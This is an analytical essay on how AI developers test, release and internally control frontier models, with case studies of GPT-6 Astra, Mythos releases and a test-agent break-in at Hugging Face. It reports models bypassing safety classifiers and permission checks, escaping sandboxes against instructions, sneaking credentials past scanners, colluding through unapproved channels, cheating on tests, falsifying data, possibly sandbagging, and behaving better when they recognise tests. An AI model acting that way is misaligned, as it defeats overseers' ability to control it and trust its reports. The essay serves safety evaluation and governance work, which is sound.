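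While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A test of 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.01%.

Companies can't make three million realistic test conversations by hand, but they can learn more from a few thousand well-designed tests of dangerous situations than from a huge random sample. Suppose a failure happens only when a user claims to be a system administrator, which occurs in one conversation in 10,000. If a company runs 3,000 tests of that situation and sees no failures, it can bound the failure rate there at 0.1%. Across all use, that is at most one failure in ten million conversations. Establishing the same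 bound with randomly chosen conversations would take 30 million tests. The calculation works only if the company has identified the situation and knows roughly how common it is, so it gives no protection against causes nobody has thought of.

The simple formula is also valid only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and often neither is true. A thousand conversations may be ten versions each of 100 scenarios. If the versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the company effectively has 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

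Real users also write in more languages, hold longer conversations and connect the model to software that the testers never saw. Some share jailbreaks, so an attack that was extremely rare on launch day can be common a week later. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, so a business that connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions may get worse behaviour than in tests that used Anthropic's.

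### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often this happens in Anthropic's automated audits. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs that the model recognized the test appear connected to a concrete choice it made.

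| Model | Audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of its audit transcripts. That figure isn't part of the same trend, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Comments about tests in a model's written reasoning are also an imperfect measure. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the online summary, attributes the increase more to extra refusals and different wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

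cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the model behaves perfectly in the 43% of transcripts where recognition affects a choice, and misbehaves 2% of the time in the rest. The audit would then report a rate of 1.14%. If the model behaved in all real work as it does when it doesn't recognise a test, the true rate would be 2%, or about 1.75 times as high. An error of that size is tolerable for common, minor faults.

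The danger is much greater if the model recognises tests mainly in certain scenarios. With Mythos Preview, the clearest cases came in the most extreme scenarios, such as a story in which a misaligned AI had stolen the model. Companies hope to detect the worst behaviour in these same scenarios. If the model recognises all of them as tests, even perfect behaviour in them is weak evidence of what it would do in a real emergency.

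Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test, both inside the model and in its words, and compares test results with monitoring of ordinary work. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This is a sensible aim, since more capable models will probably keep getting better at spotting tests. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger covert capabilities. A more direct check would be to run the same scenarios with and without weakening the model's internal signs of recognition, and publish the difference in behaviour.

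### Models that cheat and tests that are too easy

A model can also get a good score by cheating, for instance by finding the answers online or changing the program that marks its work. Suppose it passes 70 of 100 tasks and testers discover that it cheated on 20 of those. Counting all 70 would overstate what it has shown it can do, but counting only the 50 honest passes may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the other 20 without cheating. The testers have to close the loophole and run those 20 tasks again, or report both numbers. Cheating is also evidence about the model's behaviour, and a model that breaks out of its sandbox to get a better score has failed a safety test, whatever its score for ability.

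To catch or prevent cheating on tests, developers read transcripts, close off parts of the test environment and block websites that might contain answers. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 lists sites blocked for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The company also reviewed the training data for lying and for attempts to exploit faulty grading. These checks work best against known tricks, and a more capable model can find new ones.

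Some tests no longer separate strong models. If two models score 97 and 98 on a test with 100 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the models may still differ greatly on harder work. Anthropic had this problem with a test of whether a model could run an online influence campaign on its own. In July, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below the level needed. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation.

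Anthropic called the September result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning too easy to measure further improvement, and because its targets were simulated people. The second reason is good, since a campaign that persuades chatbots may not persuade humans. The first is weaker, because a saturated test can fail to show how far a model is above the warning level but gives no reason to think the model is below it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach would have meant stricter precautions until a better test was ready.

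Harder tests take time to build, so testers have begun to rely on other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had 10 business days to run a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research project and a contest to train a small language model quickly. The wider range of evidence helps make up for tests that have become too easy, but much of it comes from the company that wants to release the model.

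## Release dates, delays and the time allowed for testing

METR had ten business days to run its own tests of Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. An AI company often sets these periods by working backwards from a launch date. Testing is the last big job before launch, so delays in earlier work tend to shorten it. For example, a company might plan to finish training on 1 March, test for three weeks and launch on the 22nd. If training takes two weeks longer and the launch date stays fixed, the testers have one week. Customers and investors would be more likely to notice a later launch than a shorter test.

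Testers can save time by starting on an earlier snapshot of the model. Apollo, for example, tested a "near-final" version of Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Most flaws in a snapshot will also be in the finished model, and finding them early gives the company longer to fix them. However, late training, new instructions or new tools can change how the model behaves. The company can rerun its automated tests on the final version overnight, but it can rarely repeat a study that took experts weeks.

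Expert work is also hard to speed up. In one assessment, OpenAI's specialists told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. Stopping the assessment after a day would have found nothing, and stopping at the first success would have overstated the result.

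Some test results arrive after the decision to launch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not complete its tests of how easily monitors can follow Astra through long tasks with tools, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI rewrote parts of the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. These changes probably wouldn't have affected the decision to launch, but AISI's missing results might have.

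### When a delay pays

A simple rule compares the harm that more testing would prevent with the cost of waiting. A delay is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c × t

where *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that the extra testing finds it, *L* is the loss avoided, *c* is the cost of a day's delay and *t* is the number of days.

If, for illustration, *p* is 2%, *d* is 50% and *L* is $5 billion, the extra testing prevents an expected loss of $50 million. That would cover the cost of a delay of up to five days at $10 million a day. If the company would bear only a fifth of the loss, the testing saves it an expected $10 million, which would cover only one day.

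*d* is fixed in the rule, but testers usually find the most flaws in the first days. Suppose instead that each day of testing has a 25% chance of finding the flaw if earlier days missed it. The other numbers stay the same, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Days of delay | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net gain if the company bears the whole loss | Net gain if it bears a fifth |
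|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25 | 10 | 15.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 44% | 44 | 20 | 23.8 | −11.3 |
| 3 | 58% | 58 | 30 | 27.8 | −18.4 |
| 4 | 68% | 68 | 40 | 28.4 | −26.3 |
| 5 | 76% | 76 | 50 | 26.3 | −34.7 |

A company that would pay for all the damage now does best by testing for four days before launch, but one that would pay for only a fifth of it loses money from the first day of testing, so it launches immediately.

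The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because managers get much of their evidence about it from the tests they are thinking of cutting short. A brief test finds few problems, which makes the model look safe and a longer test look unnecessary. The loss, *L*, is also uncertain. It may be small if the company can withdraw a bad model within days, but withdrawing the model can't undo a successful attack on a power grid. Finding a flaw prevents no harm until someone fixes it, and the fix can take longer than the search.

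The harm from delaying a release may rise sharply if a rival is about to launch. Users also lose out during a delay, and if the model is good at hacking, the losses could include attacks that defenders would have used it to prevent. A later launch also doesn't protect anyone from a model that the company's own staff are already using.

For some flaws, *d* stays close to zero however long the tests last. In June 2026 METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and considered why a later model might appear to misbehave much less. The model might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR concluded that a traditional test before release cannot establish which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Without that access, extra days of testing would add cost but reveal little more.

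### GPT-4o and the shorter tests of 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

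That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's system card, which rated persuasion as a medium risk, the highest level at which the company's rules then permitted a release. OpenAI had published the card, its full explanation of why the model was safe, in August, three months after the public began using the model.

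By April 2025 such schedules had apparently become normal. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model released that month. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

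OpenAI has a point, since a program can now run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks, and the number of days alone is a poor measure of thoroughness. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. If experts needed two months to discover an ability in GPT-4, running last year's tests faster would be a poor substitute for that work. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier snapshots instead of the version it released. OpenAI answered that the two were "basically identical", which outsiders had no way to check.

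### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI made a mistake that had less to do with the time allowed for testing. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and validated users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health.

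OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its decision to launch. The new version did well in automated tests, and people liked it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and managers weighed the testers' impression against the favourable results and decided to launch. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

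The user trial was a particularly poor check because it measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI had already added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Another month of the trial would have produced more data with the same bias, but a few days spent following up the experts' doubts might have exposed the problem.

OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even if the numerical results were good. It would also build tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try models in an optional "alpha" phase. It would announce small updates too, because it had wrongly assumed that this one was too minor to explain. Under these changes, testers' concerns would formally count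 in the decision to launch, but OpenAI set no minimum time for testing.

### GPT-6 Astra from August to September 2026

The Astra case began when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The pause stopped some of Astra's training while OpenAI made its research systems more secure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

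On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgment. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model and monitoring of every task in which Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the planned delay.

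The evidence on 7 August was preliminary, but it was enough to justify a pause. If the alarm had been false, pausing would have set OpenAI's research back by some weeks. If the alarm had been right and OpenAI had carried on, a model able to attack well-defended systems would have been running in environments that OpenAI already knew were too weak.

By 18 August, some Astra work had resumed under the new rules, but OpenAI said a significant number of jobs were still on hold. Its largest planned training run was also on hold while the company used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI said the security work had come at "great cost" but gave no figure, so outsiders can't put a real number on *c*, the daily cost of the delay. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

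On 28 August, three weeks after the Critical warning, OpenAI restarted the large run. This run was for future versions of Astra, so it did not affect whether the existing model was ready for customers. OpenAI justified the restart by saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place, and it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The announcement gave no test score that the models had to reach first, so readers could not check whether the conditions were strict enough. In September OpenAI said that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, was already showing unprecedented results on its benchmarks.

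**On 1 September**, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training. So the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke into the browser described above and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

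The outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI did not cite this as a reason for the lower rating, although it could have.

**3 September.** OpenAI released the model, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal Critical finding. The Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied mainly on these:

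- In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks stood behind those refusals, and Astra refused a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky.
- A monitoring system read Astra's reasoning and actions and could stop a task that seemed unauthorised.
- Only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, could use the model's full hacking abilities, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.
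- OpenAI planted tempting targets, or honeypots, in very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.

A spokesperson told Forlini that the pause after Hugging Face and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by several weeks. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that paying users complained about the wait when OpenAI opened the model to selected organisations first, and that Altman apologised. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 two days earlier, within hours of OpenAI's announcement about the Critical threshold.

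### The argument over the timing

Celia Ford argued in Transformer that the launch was irresponsible because OpenAI relied on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring, but had weak evidence of good behaviour just as monitoring was getting worse. Astra often recognises tests, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. It can also solve harder problems than its predecessor without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes, compared with about four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

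The perfect honeypot score worried some critics more than a modest improvement would have. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought that a drop from a high rate to almost zero suggested that OpenAI had suppressed specific bad behaviours without changing the underlying motives. AISI's results give this some support. In a simulation of the summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to get the code accepted. It sometimes did so even when its instructions clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often remarked that the setting might be simulated, and when OpenAI released the model, AISI was still studying whether that explained its behaviour.

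Apollo had three days for its tests. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo cited this awareness and the short testing period in concluding that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

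Some OpenAI staff were uneasy too. About a day before the company announced the rollout, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", The Stack reported. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety work. Outside experts were also alarmed by a new design that lets Astra do part of its reasoning in a form people can't read, Fortune (2026) reported. Pachocki and colleagues replied that they had limited the design's use. OpenAI was fairly sure that the design had not caused Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

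OpenAI argues that no single protection has to be perfect, and that Astra evaded monitors mainly when told to. The company was also replacing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and behaved worse on most of these measures. Keeping customers on Sol for another month would have had risks too, though Sol was much less capable at hacking.

Other observers viewed the pause more favorably than the launch. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

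By Toner's standard, the August pause was well justified and the September date less so. More time would have let AISI finish work that bore directly on two of the open questions: whether monitors can follow Astra through long tasks, and whether Astra attacks outside targets only when it believes they are simulated. It would not have stopped Astra from recognising tests. OpenAI had already chosen a limited first group of organisations and could have kept the model with them until those results came in, which would have been much less disruptive than withholding it from everyone. Instead, it promised access to all paying customers within days.

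### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in April, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. In June it launched Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

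A restricted release makes it much easier for a company to wait a long time before releasing a model to the public. The daily cost of waiting falls, because some customers are already paying for the model and using it to repair their systems. The expected loss also falls, because far fewer strangers can misuse the model. Anthropic took about two months between the partners' version and the public one, while OpenAI planned a gap of days.

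The partners also had time to fix flaws before criminals could use a similar model to find them. That advantage lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so its value depends on how quickly the partners fix the flaws.

Limiting a model's release to partners does little to prevent harm from a model that misbehaves on its own. A partner's computers are as exposed as anyone else's, and perhaps more so if the partner runs a bank or a power grid and gives the model wide access. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios noted that this was a reversal, since Anthropic had long been more publicly cautious than OpenAI.

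Much of the harm falls on defenders outside the chosen group. When Hugging Face was trying to contain the attack by OpenAI's models, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the work looked like hacking, so it used an open Chinese model instead. A small hospital or a volunteer software project is even less likely to be on a developer's list, and its systems may need repair more urgently than those of the large firms on the list.

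By September both companies offered the public a guarded model and gave freer access to organisations they had vetted. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says, "Every lab now has a model you can't use." OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. It did not say what rate of misuse or wrongful refusals would meet this condition. Without such a threshold, the plan cannot settle a disagreement between a product manager who wants wider access next month and a safety lead who wants another quarter.

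## Controls on models used only inside the company

Employees usually get a model much earlier than customers do. Anthropic's staff had wide use of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. The model behind most of July's break-in at Hugging Face never went through a launch review, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

Internal use can be riskier than public use even though far fewer people are involved. The internal version of a model often has fewer safeguards, and it may be able to reach the company's code, research results and computing clusters, which a customer's copy can't. Companies also use it to help build the next model, and this is the use that Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about most in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goals, could plant faults in the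 code or training data it writes for its successor, and nobody would find them without looking. A review of the successor just before launch would then rely partly on tools that the scheming model had helped to write.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems with a model used only inside the company. When a public product misbehaves, users complain and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such public complaints, and that most legal duties begin only at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though only small and not very robust ones.

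### From approval to shutdown

Suppose a company has trained a model that is much better at coding than the last one, and its engineers want to use it.

Stix and colleagues propose that before a company uses a model internally, an Internal Deployment Team of employees should test it and write a report. A separate board, preferably of outside experts, would then read the report and decide whether to approve the model's use. The tests should look for scheming in particular, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests can make every other result misleading. An outside board is only a partial safeguard, since the company may be able to overrule or disband it.

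The board would then set out who can use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access and the sales team none. The model also needs limits, such as which code it can change and when its passwords expire. Stix and colleagues suggest capping the share of critical code that a model can write on its own, and borrowing from the nuclear weapons rule that no one person can act alone.

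**Isolation.** The company tests models for dangerous abilities in a sandbox cut off from the internet and from its other systems. Relying on a single barrier is a poor choice, because a hacking test measures the same skill the model would need to break through it.

**Monitoring.** Usually a second AI model reads the actions of the model being monitored and, where possible, its chain of thought. OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents this way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the system checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which staff had deliberately provoked to test it. It raised no alerts at the highest level, and it caught every case that employees had reported separately. Because it checked actions after the agents had taken them, it could limit the damage but not prevent the first harmful step.

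A company should decide in advance which model behaviour requires pausing a run, how long staff have to investigate and who can approve a restart. A named person on duty should receive the alert and be able to stop the work without permission from the team running it. Otherwise the decision falls to researchers who may lose a week's results if they stop the run.

### What companies say they do

The Future of Life Institute asked about internal use in its surveys for the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index. Five companies answered each time. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, called the first set of answers "a win for transparency", although some disclosed very little.

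OpenAI said in both 2025 and 2026 that outside safety tests had taken place after broad internal use had begun. In its 2025 answers, published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that models at or near the Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no Critical models. Its view of the risk had changed by 2026, when it said that internal use becomes a concern at the High level of hacking ability, because a model might then be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use. The institute based that advice on evidence from before the break-in at Hugging Face.

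The other answers in 2025 ranged from no formal requirements for internal use to the same requirements as for a public release. The table combines the 2026 answers with what the institute found in public documents.

| Company | Stated controls on internal use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI monitor on all standard internal coding agents |
| Anthropic | Safeguards that vary with the product and type of harm. For its automated-research threshold, a promise to log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs |
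| Google DeepMind | For models that reach a threshold for stealth and awareness of their situation, a risk assessment that covers high-risk internal uses, with added safeguards if needed |
| Meta | Regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate" |
| Z.ai | Formal rules, less strict than for public release. Logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all use, and live monitoring |
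| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public plan found |

Z.ai gave the most specific list, but it has published no safety framework to check the list against. Anthropic described its approach as "nuanced" and "rigorous", which is hard to check. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including enforcing rules on internal use against everyone up to the chief executive, but has not promised to adopt them alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. That might affect the grades it gives, but the companies wrote the survey answers themselves.

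### A model that worked for too long

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when people used the model for other work.

Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this model often kept trying. In one test, researchers told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's public instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries credited it.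 In another case, the model got a login credential past a scanner meant to block credentials, and told the user what it was doing.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these failures. Its safety controls were designed mainly to check one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing jobs without a good reason, which a stricter reviewer might have rated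 as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This is a good example of what limited internal use is for. Few people had the model, someone was monitoring it, and the company withdrew it when it misbehaved. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of failures or replayed cases, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the model became. The new monitor also has a weakness. When it stops a session, the user, who most wants the job finished, decides whether to continue.

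### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July. That same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models, with many product safeguards turned off, as is usual in such tests. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but the technical limits failed, and the agents shared discoveries and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to intervene.

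| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unapproved message channel, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and begin closing the gaps |
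| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI, having read that Hugging Face was attacked, asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the tests to the attack, then tells Hugging Face and the public |

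Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the shutdown. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message channel and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the 5 July response. But the team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen agents using the channel.

The leaders therefore treated the events of 5 July as an ordinary security problem. They sensibly removed exposed credentials, closed known gaps and rebuilt the damaged service. But the model had been training during the weeks when agents could use the channel and reach the internet, and rebuilding the service couldn't undo anything the model had learned. If the leaders had known that agents were cooperating to get round their limits, they would have had good reason to ask whether the same model would do it again, as it did within about a day of the restart.

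The 27 June decision is harder to blame on poor communication, because the responders had traced the activity correctly and still let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that people expect hacking during a hacking test, so they need a clear rule for deciding when it has gone outside the test.

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be right, but the comparison is generous because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

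A filter that blocks hacking requests would ruin a hacking test, but a monitor that only reads what the model does wouldn't change the score. The need to measure the model's full ability therefore doesn't explain the missing monitors.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI has published far more about its failure than either of them, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour separately. The greater detail about OpenAI does not show that its controls were the worst.

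### What OpenAI changed

Besides tightening isolation and widening its monitoring, OpenAI changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A pause within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted about three days.

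On 27 June, staff could let the test run unless they saw a reason to stop it, but under the new rule a severe alert stops a test unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as severe, and in late August OpenAI was still writing the triggers. These are to include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised cooperation between agents. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

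OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must join a response, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The rule on restarts matters most for the mistake of 7 July. A restart should require someone to explain why the behaviour happened, as well as how staff closed the gap. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee helped review the repairs, but OpenAI didn't say that either must approve before similar tests resume.

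OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. It now trains models to recognise a broken or impossible task and either ask for help or stop. It also plans to test alignment throughout development, including in models that only staff use and models that help to train other models.

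The clean-up exposed a simpler weakness, since a company can't reliably stop a model if it doesn't know where every copy is running. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, but six days later they found another version still in use.

### What companies could tell outsiders

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose regular reports on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the main computing systems. Their definition includes models that are also on sale, because a public model can do more damage when it has access to a company's training code. The reports would cover what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. If a company can't answer everything,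 four questions come first:

- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first question might have exposed OpenAI's problem before July. The company had publicly described its monitoring of coding agents, but to answer fully, it would have had to say that some hacking tests had no such monitoring.

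Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Reports tied to product launches would be easier to produce but would miss models like OpenAI's prototype. Companies would publish a summary and give the details in confidence to regulators and trusted reviewers. Stix and colleagues also favour sharing test results and safeguards with selected government agencies, and would have companies and governments draw up emergency plans together.

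Secrecy has some justification. A detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. News that a company had moved much of its compute to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that companies might look less hard for problems if they had to report what they found. Confidential reports reduce these risks but are difficult to check without access to the models and systems. Some laws already require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so much of the extra work would be making those reports specific.

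### Research speed and the right standard

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work. Much of this disruption came from repairing weak systems in a hurry, and a company that built the controls earlier would probably face less of it.

Pausing everyday work may cause little delay. If each of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's coding monitor had stopped a session for half an hour, the pauses would have totaled 500 hours over five months and tens of millions of sessions. Stopping a large training run, however, can leave thousands of chips idle. Too many false alarms would also lead staff to ignore the monitor. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

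Requiring approval before wide use can slow work more. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. At that rate, an engineer loses about three days of ordinary work by waiting a day for the model, and about three months by waiting a month. This helps to explain why Anthropic's review of the model lasted 24 hours. A short review followed by use in a small group is a reasonable compromise if wider access depends on what the group finds.

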